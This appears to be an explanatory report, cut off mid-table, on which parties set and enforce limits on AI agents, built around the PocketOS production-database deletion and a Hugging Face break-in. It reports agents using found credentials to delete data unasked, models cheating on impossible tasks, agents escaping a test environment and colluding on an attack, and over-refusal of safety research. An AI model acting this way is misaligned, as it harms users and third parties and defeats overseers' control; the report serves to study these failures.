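# Who sets and enforces the limits on what AI may do: providers, developers, platforms, regulators and users

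## AI actions, their limits and the parties who set them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer, so it can order a pair of headphones as well as recommend them. In 2026 agents send messages, run software, delete data and spend money for people and companies. Each of these is an action, meaning a step that changes something outside the agent. Submitting a form on a web page is an action, but reading the page is not.

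Several parties can limit what an AI agent does. The company that trains the model can train it to refuse some requests, and the company that builds the agent can leave out a tool. A shop can block agents, a government can forbid a practice, and the person who hands over a task can take the final step themselves. Many of these parties never deal with one another directly, so it is often unclear who has to do what, and who is responsible when an agent does something nobody wanted.

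### From a request to an effect

Suppose someone asks an agent for wireless headphones at no more than $100. The model at the centre of the agent can only produce text. It "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. Other software has to carry out the actions the text describes.

The developer (whoever builds an agent or application on a model) sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and a description of the inputs each tool takes. The model responds with a tool call, a structured block of text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, the call might name a shop-search tool and fill in "wireless headphones" and a maximum price. The developer's code reads the call, runs the search and sends the results back to the model. The model may then produce a second call to put an item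 in a basket and a third to check out. The loop normally runs until the model produces an ordinary answer instead of another call.

Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer usually sees what ran only afterwards. Whoever runs the code can refuse a tool call before it takes effect.

Payment brings in more companies. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, buy things for US subscribers to its Pro plan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once. When the agent is ready to buy the headphones, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed.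 The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. No money moves until the shop charges the token, after which it sends the headphones.

### Limits, declared and enforced

A limit is a rule on which actions an agent may take, on what, in what amount, and with whose approval. Most people would understand "Don't go mad with my card", but a payment system cannot check a charge against it. A limit that software can apply has up to five parts: the action (pay), the object (this basket, at this shop), the amount (up to $100), the condition (before midnight tonight) and the approver (the cardholder).

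The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a published specification for purchases through agents, has a format for such a limit. In the protocol's *Delegate payment*, every request for a payment token carries an "allowance". One sample allowance permits a single payment of at most $100, to one named merchant, for one numbered checkout session, before a stated date and time. That covers four of the five parts. The allowance has no field for the fifth, the approver, because the buyer authorises the payment earlier, on the agent's screen. It also has no field for the goods, so a payment provider that sees only the allowance could refuse a charge of $101 but could not tell what was being bought. The format allows only one-time payments, which excludes a standing permission such as "up to $200 of groceries a month". Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to want that sort of permission eventually,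 with limits by spending, category or period.

Declaring a limit and enforcing it can each happen without the other. Declaring a limit means stating it in a form that the other parties, or their software, can read and rely on. Enforcing it means preventing, stopping or penalising actions that exceed it.

A shop's terms of use might forbid orders placed by software, but this limit isn't enforced if the checkout accepts any valid card and staff never look for agents' orders. Only developers who read the terms will keep their agents away, and the rest will face no penalty.

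A firewall setting or a fraud score can also stop an agent's purchase that the user has approved and the shop wants, and the agent's developer may not have been told about the setting. This is already a practical problem. OpenAI has warned that some websites may block agents' purchases unintentionally, and that fraud systems may flag legitimate ones, leading a bank to decline the payment or a shop to cancel the order. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) tells businesses to make sure agents are "not inadvertently blocked", and the company has published guidance on letting its agents through.

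Often one party declares the limit and another enforces it. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Architecture*, the agent's operator obtains the payment token, the seller sets the price and fulfils the order, and the payment provider keeps the charge within the maximum amount stated in the allowance.

### The five parties and the outsider

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names three primary parties: the "model developer", the "system deployer", who builds and runs the agent, and the user. According to the paper, each can restrict an agent's actions, whether in the model, in the software around it or in the user's own settings. Other writers use these terms differently. Here, the model provider is the company that trains a model and supplies it to others (the EU AI Act uses "provider" more broadly), and the developer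 is whoever builds on the model. "Deployer" is used only in its legal sense of an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, which makes it a business user. The other two parties are platforms and regulators.

The model provider knows most about the model's training and test results, and shapes how the model behaves when it has no instructions on a point. In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues suggest one such default, which is to assume that users would prefer the agent not to spend their money. The provider mostly doesn't know how the model is being used. For example, a developer can connect a Claude model to a tool that deletes records, and the model receives only the developer's description of the tool and the results it returns. Shavit and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider in 2023 could not guarantee to anyone downstream how its model would behave.

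The developer picks the model's tools, writes its standing instructions and designs the screen where the user approves or rejects its actions. The developer may know the field, such as medicine or travel, better than the model provider or even the user, but it knows much less about how the model works. Norhashim writes in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion among industry, government and academic participants in Singapore, that firms building on models often need detailed information from the models' makers, who have trade secrets to protect.

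A platform is a service through which agents reach users or on which they act, such as a cloud host, a shop or a payment network. A shop usually sees the order but not the conversation that led to it, though it fully controls its own checkout. Retailers have used that control differently. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), an agent can finish an order at the shopping channel QVC. The fashion group Tapestry offers its goods through Google's AI tools but does not let agents use its own site's checkout. Amazon blocks other companies' agents while developing its own. Payment networks control the payment step. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026, Quartz reported that OpenAI would enable agents to browse, compare and buy, while Visa would authorise the payments and watch for fraud.

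Regulators can impose rules and penalties on every firm in their territory, which no company can do to its rivals. But they take no part in individual purchases and tend to learn of bad ones afterward. Participants at the Singapore roundtable also worried that regulators might lack experience with AI, and that changing the rules too often would confuse the people who had to follow them.

Users know what a task is for, which matters because a request seldom spells out everything they want. They can also decline to delegate, set a ceiling or refuse an approval, although how much they control in practice depends on how much the agent does without asking. Norhashim, however, describes users as psychologically distant from the controls, and so inclined to trust the system too much and to feel less responsible for it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based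 agentic systems*, add that a user may be unable to tell that an agent has a defect, or to change the agent even after spotting one.

An AI's actions may also harm people who have no part in the arrangement. If an agent tidies a shared drive for one employee and deletes a colleague's files, the colleague did not choose the tool, accept its terms or see an approval screen.

One firm can hold several of these roles. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI is the model provider, the developer of the agents and the operator of the wallet they pay with. Amazon builds agents and also runs a shop that agents try to use. Firms can also share a role. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that an outside firm builds on OpenAI's model and tools. OpenAI is the model developer, but the two companies share the role of system deployer, because OpenAI runs the infrastructure and the outside firm supplies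 the interface and the instructions. If the outside firm also fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on its own data, it may take on part of the model developer's role too. Their white paper does not address how firms that share a role should divide its duties.

The roles overlap most with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A person who runs such a model at home, fine-tunes it, writes the code for its tools and gives it tasks is the developer, host and user, and to some extent the model provider. The company that first trained the model is still a separate party, but it cannot take back the copy. The limits that others can still enforce against this person come from the services on which the agent acts and from the law. However, participants at the Singapore roundtable noted that regulation aimed at large companies may work poorly for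 open-source projects, which often involve many small, independent contributors.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Writers on AI often use these three words interchangeably. Gabison and Xian, for instance, define liability as "the legal responsibility for one's actions". Distinguishing the words is useful because they can apply to different parties.

Responsibility is a duty, held in advance, to make sure something is done or prevented. Accountability is the obligation to answer to someone who can impose consequences, by explaining and justifying what happened. Liability is the legal obligation to pay, or to accept a penalty, for a harm or a breach.

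If a shop charges $140 to a token with a $100 ceiling, issued for a purchase through ChatGPT, and the payment provider's software lets the charge through, the payment provider has failed in its responsibility under the protocol to enforce the ceiling. OpenAI, whose agent placed the order, is accountable if a consumer-protection agency demands an explanation from it and can open a formal investigation when the answer is poor. This is true even if OpenAI's own software worked as intended. The customer wants $40 back. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI is not the merchant of record (the business that formally makes the sale), and the merchant and its payment provider handle refunds and chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses). If their contract puts the cost of refunds on the merchant, the shop is liable.

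### The cheesecake and the plane ticket

The 2023 white paper gives an early, much simpler example of a harm that several parties could have prevented. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Shavit and colleagues name four parties who could have prevented an AI agent's mistaken purchase of an airline ticket. The model developer could have made the system more reliable and better at following what users want. The system deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to let a system known for mistakes make purchases. The airline could have required a human to consent to the purchase. The list does not include regulators or the company that issued the payment card.

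The example was hypothetical, but two of its four safeguards now have real counterparts. ChatGPT Wallet's approval step corresponds to the system deployer's safeguard, and would have shown the user the flight to Japan before any money moved. It works only if the user checks the purchase, and the white paper warns that people who must approve many decisions give each one less thought. The airline's safeguard has a stricter counterpart. In November 2026, United Airlines barred AI agents from booking any flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

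When four parties can act, each can blame the others, and Shavit and colleagues warn that the blame may fall on one that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. They propose that at least one "human entity", which may be a person or a company but not an AI system alone, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They do not specify which one. More of the responsibility may fall on the doctor when a doctor uses an agent to make diagnoses in a hospital, but on the company when a company sells the same agent to the public as a diagnostic app.

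Any one of the four could have prevented the ticket purchase on its own. The broader claim that no single party can make agents' actions safe in general requires separate premises.

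## The argument that no single party can make AI actions safe alone

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) states that making agents, including the company's own, secure and reliable is more than "any single company working alone" can achieve. A company that sells agents has an interest in sharing the burden of making them safe, so the claim needs an argument that doesn't depend on who makes it. "Safe" here means that an agent can do useful work with little risk of serious harm to its user or anyone else. "Alone" means that one party's safeguards would be enough whatever the others did.

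The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an action is safe depends on facts spread among the parties.
2. Each party can block only some actions.
3. Every safeguard sometimes fails.
4. Useful agents need some discretion and some access to real systems, so refusing everything is no solution.

If each party has only some of the facts and some of the powers, any one party will meet dangerous actions that it cannot recognise or cannot stop. Because safeguards fail, some of the actions it could have stopped will also get through. It could avoid both problems by blocking everything, but that would make the agent useless.

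An incident at a small software company in April 2026 is a better test of these premises than OpenAI's hypothetical example of a plane ticket, because it really happened and the people involved disagree about whose fault it was.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which those firms relied on. Cursor had built the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and Railway, a cloud host, stored the database. In this report's terms, Anthropic was the model provider, Cursor the developer, Railway the platform and PocketOS the user.

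Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Crane wrote it before the data came back and had already contacted lawyers. Railway gave its own version in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In both accounts, the agent found a Railway token on the user's side and used it to delete a production volume (a block of storage). Only Crane describes the agent's instructions, how it came to look for the token, and what it wrote afterwards.

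By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into login details that did not match. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one command, and the database was gone in nine seconds.

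Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, give 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th, and the article also puts the deletion one day after an announcement made on 23 April.

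The backups seemed to have gone too. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he writes, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

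Cooper restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening, using backups that Railway keeps for disasters, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane's message announcing the recovery is dated 27 April. Accounts differ on how much data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remained, but Crane had described the same gap before the recovery, so the report may have repeated his earlier account.

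Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but blamed Railway's design more heavily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). He left the model's part for a later post. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's set-up screens had steered the customer towards a token with too much access, and that the route the agent used had no undo. He also pointed out that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

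Outsiders examined the customer's role more closely. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, asked in Hackread's report why anyone gave an agent production credentials "without a circuit breaker". The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production code. If Crane is right, nobody knowingly made that decision, because the agent found the credentials in a file. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, faulted Railway for its all-powerful tokens and PocketOS for storing one in its code. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

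### Who knew what

Developers often delete old test volumes without harm, and they use the same command whether a volume holds unneeded data or a company's bookings. Several facts made this deletion dangerous, and no party knew all of them.

PocketOS wanted nothing deleted and knew that rental firms depended on the database, but if Crane is right, it did not know what the token could do. Railway knew what the token could do and knew about the disaster backups, but it received only a command with a valid token. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system handled the command as it would one from any automated script. Nothing in the command showed that the agent was supposed to be working on a test copy.

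In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had sometimes found and used access tokens belonging to other people, The American Bazaar reported. Anyone who knew both this and what was in PocketOS's files would have had good reason to worry. But Anthropic could not see the files, and Crane's post gives no sign that he knew about the test results.

In what Crane calls a confession, the agent said it had "guessed" that deleting the volume would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared it. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. A model generates such an explanation in response to a question, as it generates any other text, and the explanation need not match the process behind the earlier command. But the agent did lack another fact, which environments used the volume, and Railway held that information.

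This premise is easy to overstate, because a party can stop an action without knowing every fact. It only needs to know enough to see that the action might be serious and hard to reverse. Crane argues that Railway should have warned that a running service was using the volume. Railway could have given that warning without knowing the agent's task.

The premise has more force when a dangerous request and a legitimate one look identical. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Its staff submitted the attacker's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, and the providers' safety filters blocked them. The filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The commands were the same whoever sent them, and the providers had no dependable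 way to check who was asking or why. Hugging Face did the analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

### What each party could have stopped

Each of the four companies could have done something differently in April.

Anthropic could have trained the model to stop and ask more reliably when it met an obstacle, but the company had no control over Railway's tokens or where PocketOS kept them.

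Cursor controlled the software that carried out the model's commands, so it could have held the deletion until a person approved it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" against commands that could alter or destroy production systems. Why they did not stop this command is unknown, since Cursor had not explained. One of the standing instructions that the agent quoted afterwards may offer a clue, as it prohibited destructive "git commands", which are commands to a tool that tracks changes in code. Deleting a volume at a cloud host is far more destructive than those commands, but it is not a git command.

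Railway could have asked for confirmation, issued tokens with narrower permissions by default, or delayed the deletion. It already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through its website, so that customers could change their minds, but the older programming interface that the agent used had no such delay.

PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup with another company. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether it could also have chosen a weaker token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and that each is "effectively root", meaning it has full control. Abdelwahab lists several levels of access, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest. Both complaints may be fair, because a narrower token is little protection if the screen for creating one doesn't make the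 choice clear, which Abdelwahab admits was the case.

A regulator could have required delayed deletion in advance but could hardly have stepped in during those nine seconds. The rental firms and the people waiting for cars had no say in any of it.

Any one of several changes would probably have prevented the accident that afternoon. This is consistent with the premise, which concerns everything an agent might do, because a party that can prevent one accident may be unable to prevent another. Cursor's approval screen cannot stop a different agent that finds the same token. Railway's delay cannot protect a file on somebody's laptop, and PocketOS could not have rewritten Railway's interface.

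### How safeguards fail together

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, show that a safeguard can be only partly effective. In one test, Anthropic gave the model coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and counted how often it cheated. With minimal instructions, it cheated 50% of the time. When told to report an unreasonable task and not to fake a solution, it still cheated 23% of the time. In another test, the model operated ordinary computer programs and often worked around obstacles without asking for approval. Unlike earlier models, it did so even when its instructions discouraged it.

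Anthropic tested data deletion separately, in a set of coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes. Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious in these scenarios than the model before it. About two months later, an agent running Opus 4.6 wiped PocketOS's volume. This doesn't contradict the test results, because a model can improve on average and still fail in a particular case.

The usual remedy for an imperfect safeguard is to add more safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that four safeguards each miss 1 dangerous action in 10. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the chance that all four miss the same action is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

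Now suppose that in 2% of cases a common cause defeats all four at once, and that they fail independently in the other 98%. The chance that a dangerous action gets through is then 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0001), which comes to about 0.0201, or 1 in 50. The common cause looks small beside a miss rate of 1 in 10, yet it makes the whole arrangement about 200 times worse. It also determines which improvements are worth making:

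| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Four independent safeguards, each missing 1 in 10 | 1 |
| The same four, with a common cause that defeats all of them in 2% of cases | 201 |
| A fifth safeguard, which the common cause also defeats | 200 |
| Four safeguards that each miss only 1 in 20, with the 2% common cause | 200 |
| The original four, with the common cause cut to 1% of cases | 101 |

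Adding a layer or doubling the quality of every layer achieves almost nothing here. Halving the common cause halves the risk.

PocketOS had at least three layers of protection. Anthropic had trained the model to avoid reckless deletions, Cursor had given it standing instructions, and PocketOS had added safety rules of its own. All three depended on the model complying with them, so they all failed when the model produced the wrong command. Crane concludes from the loss that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the companies that receive an agent's commands need to enforce the limits.

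The ordinary backups had a similar weakness, since by Crane's account they were in the same volume as the data. Railway's disaster backups were stored elsewhere and survived. The same precaution had saved UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in an earlier case that didn't involve AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* describes how Google Cloud deleted the fund's systems, but UniSuper had kept backups outside Google's cloud.

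The arithmetic shows a need for several independent safeguards, but one company could run them all if they had little in common. Safeguards at different companies can also share mistakes if they rely on the same model. Still, different owners tend to have different software, staff and information, which makes a shared failure less likely. The main reason to involve more than one party is that the necessary facts and powers are spread among them. Because safeguards sometimes fail, even a party with the right facts and powers needs another party as backup.

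### Why refusing everything is no solution

A model that declined every action would never delete a database, but it would be useless to PocketOS, which wanted its code fixed.

According to Anthropic, an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the independence that makes it useful, but one that never stops may misread what its user wanted. Anthropic therefore trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations. It reports that on complex tasks Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This suggests that the training has some effect, but not that Claude pauses at the right times. Since people give each approval less thought when there are many, Anthropic's coding agent can instead show the user a complete plan to approve before it starts.

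Overly restrictive safeguards can block safety work. Hugging Face's investigators lost the use of commercial models during an emergency. Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models had refused around 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, apparently because the requests resembled attempts at misuse. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of the same set.

A ban may also fail to keep agents out. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of corporate security, warns that employees will adopt agents even if told not to, and that the company will then be unable to monitor the agents or switch them off. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in discouraging bans. Still, the warning is plausible, because some employees already work around bans on office software.

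The premise rules out refusing everything as a general policy, but it doesn't justify giving an agent broad access that its work doesn't require. The PocketOS agent needed to edit code and run tests in staging. It could also delete production storage, which it did not need to do.

Railway's eventual fix falls between the two. Crane had demanded that destructive commands require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That would have disrupted customers whose automated scripts had long run such commands without a person present. Railway instead extended its 48-hour delay to the programming interface, so scripts can still order deletions and people have two days to reverse them.

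### A platform can close one route by itself

That fix is also the best counterexample to the argument, because with it Railway alone has come close to completely solving the problem for one action on its own platform. Abdelwahab writes that, with the delay in place, "this issue can't happen moving forward". If the delay works as he describes, Railway can enforce it without help, and it applies to every agent regardless of how careful the agent is, which company trained the model or what instructions the user wrote.

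This is consistent with the argument, which concerns agents' actions in general. A delayed deletion protects only a customer who notices within 48 hours. It does not stop an agent from overwriting records in a database that is never deleted, or from emailing them to the wrong person, and it does not protect data kept elsewhere. In September 2026 an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). Another agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

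Abdelwahab overstates the protection provided by another of Railway's safeguards, a connection designed for agents, with short-lived access and a fixed set of tools. He writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The connection does limit an agent to those tools, but only if the agent has no other way into Railway's systems, and the customer has to help ensure that. The PocketOS agent did its damage by using a token it found in a file to bypass the routes that Railway had made safer.

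Guarding against one kind of harmful action at a time is still very useful. Deletions, payments and a few other actions account for much of the harm an agent could do quickly, and a platform that makes them reversible removes the worst outcomes for all its customers. But these safeguards cannot guarantee safety against ways of causing harm that nobody has thought of yet.

### Would a better model be enough?

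A well-aligned model, meaning one that reliably acts as its users and developers intend, would have stopped at the login mismatch and asked instead of deleting the volume. Nobody would have needed to narrow the token's permissions or add a delay to the interface. This objection holds for the PocketOS incident, and it has some support from Anthropic's tests, where Opus 4.6 cheated less than its predecessor and took more care with destructive commands.

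Crane had expected the objection. PocketOS was already using what he calls "the best model the industry sells", with explicit safety rules. In July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), a report on a Russian security news site. Backups saved only part of the data. These are anecdotes, and they can't establish whether the newer model was more dangerous without data on how many tasks each model completed safely. They do show that using a better model was not yet enough to prevent such accidents.

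It is also hard to know when a model is good enough. One of Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries, built from about 750 starting scenarios. The model handles far more than that in public use, and Anthropic states that tests on this scale are "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". Outside and internal analysis also suggested that the model could often tell a test from real use, so tests may somewhat overstate how well it behaves. If a model goes badly wrong once in a million tasks, an audit of this size will probably miss the fault, but users would meet it about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

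Even a model with perfect intentions can act on false information. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Anthropic trains its models to recognise these attacks and monitors for them, but does not claim that these defences will stop every attack. It also asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. A model with better judgement checks more and assumes less, which reduces the risk from both false and missing information, but it cannot check facts that nobody has made available to it.

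The hardest problem is that nobody can make everyone use an aligned model. A platform receives commands from many agents and generally cannot tell which models produced them. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model with no restrictions. A provider that built a perfectly aligned model would make its own customers safer, but Hugging Face would still need to guard its servers against agents running on other models.

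### One firm in every role

If the problem is that information and powers are split among companies, having one company take every role might solve it. The Hugging Face break-in comes close to testing this idea, because the attacker turned out to be a set of OpenAI's agents.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had trained the models, and it ran the agents, hosted the test environment and set the tasks. To see the models' full ability, it had left off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. The agents were supposed to stay inside the test environment, isolated from the internet and from one another.

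*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could pass by cheating. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined anyway.

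The episode also illustrates that agents are poor checks on one another when they run on the same few models and have the same incentive to pass a test. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack picked up, more than 90% quickly joined in.

OpenAI had access to more of the relevant facts than any other party, but it did not put them together in time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. This chronology comes from OpenAI's later report, as summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring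 had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI (2026) gave a slightly different account in its announcement of 21 July. It said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's own systems. Both statements can be true, but Hugging Face detected the attack first.

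METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period METR investigated and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope, so the finding that the monitoring was inadequate rests on OpenAI's own report and Forlini's reading of it.

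The incident doesn't prove that one firm could never make AI actions safe alone. OpenAI had switched off some of its protections on purpose, and tighter isolation or better monitoring might have prevented it. But other companies have had related trouble. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Putting every role in one firm evidently doesn't ensure that the right people see the right facts, because a warning can sit in one department for a week.

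More basically, no firm holds every role once an agent's actions reach somebody else's property. OpenAI had all the roles inside its own test. When the agents reached Hugging Face, a second platform was involved, with its own servers and security staff, and OpenAI did not control how well that platform's defences worked. A company could keep every role only by keeping every action inside its own systems, but most of what people want from agents, such as buying things and writing to other people, happens outside them. Isolation can slow research too. After the break-in, OpenAI accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity".

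Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, added that the solution would be open and collaborative, with broad access to AI for every defender. This second claim goes well beyond the first. The break-in shows the value of a defender who doesn't depend on the attacker's owner to raise the alarm, but not that everyone should have the most capable models.

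### What the argument leaves open

The argument supports the conclusion that when agents act on systems belonging to several organisations, safety generally requires safeguards from more than one party. It doesn't show that every action needs safeguards from all five parties, since two well-placed, independent safeguards may protect better than five that fail together.

Needing several parties to make AI actions safe does not mean they should share the work equally. In the PocketOS accident, some could do far more than others. Railway protected all its customers against the same accident by changing one interface. Acting alone, each customer would have had to discover the danger, then find and replace its old tokens. Cursor could add an approval step for everyone who used its agent. PocketOS could protect only itself, though it alone could decide which files the agent could reach. The rental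 firms suffered much of the immediate harm and could have done little except keep their own copies of the bookings.

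## Why a shared duty can go undone

Safe agents may need safeguards from several parties, but when a model provider, a developer, a platform and a user could each prevent a bad purchase by an agent, each has some reason to leave the job to the other three. Thompson (2017) writes in *Designing Responsibility* that "if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it".

Perhaps nobody pays for the precaution that would have prevented an accident, and afterwards it may be impossible to say who should answer for it. A company that expects to escape blame also has less reason to spend money on precautions.

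### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of placing blame among many contributors. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole group.

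The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to her analysis. She found many hands at four levels. A software company may have no single person responsible for every decision, separate teams write separate parts of the product, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning adds more people, since some choose the data and others choose among the trained versions. A developer who builds on an existing model also inherits the decisions that went into it.

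Matthias describes a different problem in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator answers for what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle. Matthias concludes that neither is then morally responsible or liable, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the gap in responsibility.

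A complete record of every company's decisions would show which problem an accident involved. If the record showed who had been careless, the problem was only one of many hands, and better record-keeping would solve it. If everyone had taken reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, there would be a responsibility gap that no record could close. Many hands can obscure the blame even when no AI is involved, as in an oil spill, and a responsibility gap could arise even if one person built and ran a machine alone.

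Some philosophers doubt that responsibility disappears in such cases. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility for joint actions are "too quick", and blame the method behind them. Thompson also thinks that individuals escape responsibility too easily. A common excuse is that someone else would have done the same thing. If that excuse worked for one person, it would work for everyone else involved, and nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did.

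Thompson also has a good answer to the defence that a mistake was unpredictable, although he was writing about organisations, not learning machines. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake is still at fault if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. A company can likewise take precautions against a known kind of accident without predicting each one. Nobody could have predicted which token an agent would find in PocketOS's files, but Anthropic's tests had already shown the model using tokens that belonged to other people.

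This makes the responsibility gap much narrower than Matthias suggests, though it leaves room for accidents of a kind nobody had reason to expect. Thompson also concedes that even after everyone at fault has received their share of the blame, the harm can be far greater than the faults added together.

### Three ways to depend on other people's efforts

Economists approach shared duties through incentives. A party free-rides when it benefits from a safeguard but leaves others to provide it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a system whose reliability depends on several parties' efforts. Each party's expected payoff is the chance that the system works, multiplied by what a working system is worth to that party, minus the cost of that party's own effort. Varian considers three ways the efforts might combine.

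| Case | What protection depends on | Example with AI agents | Who determines the level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
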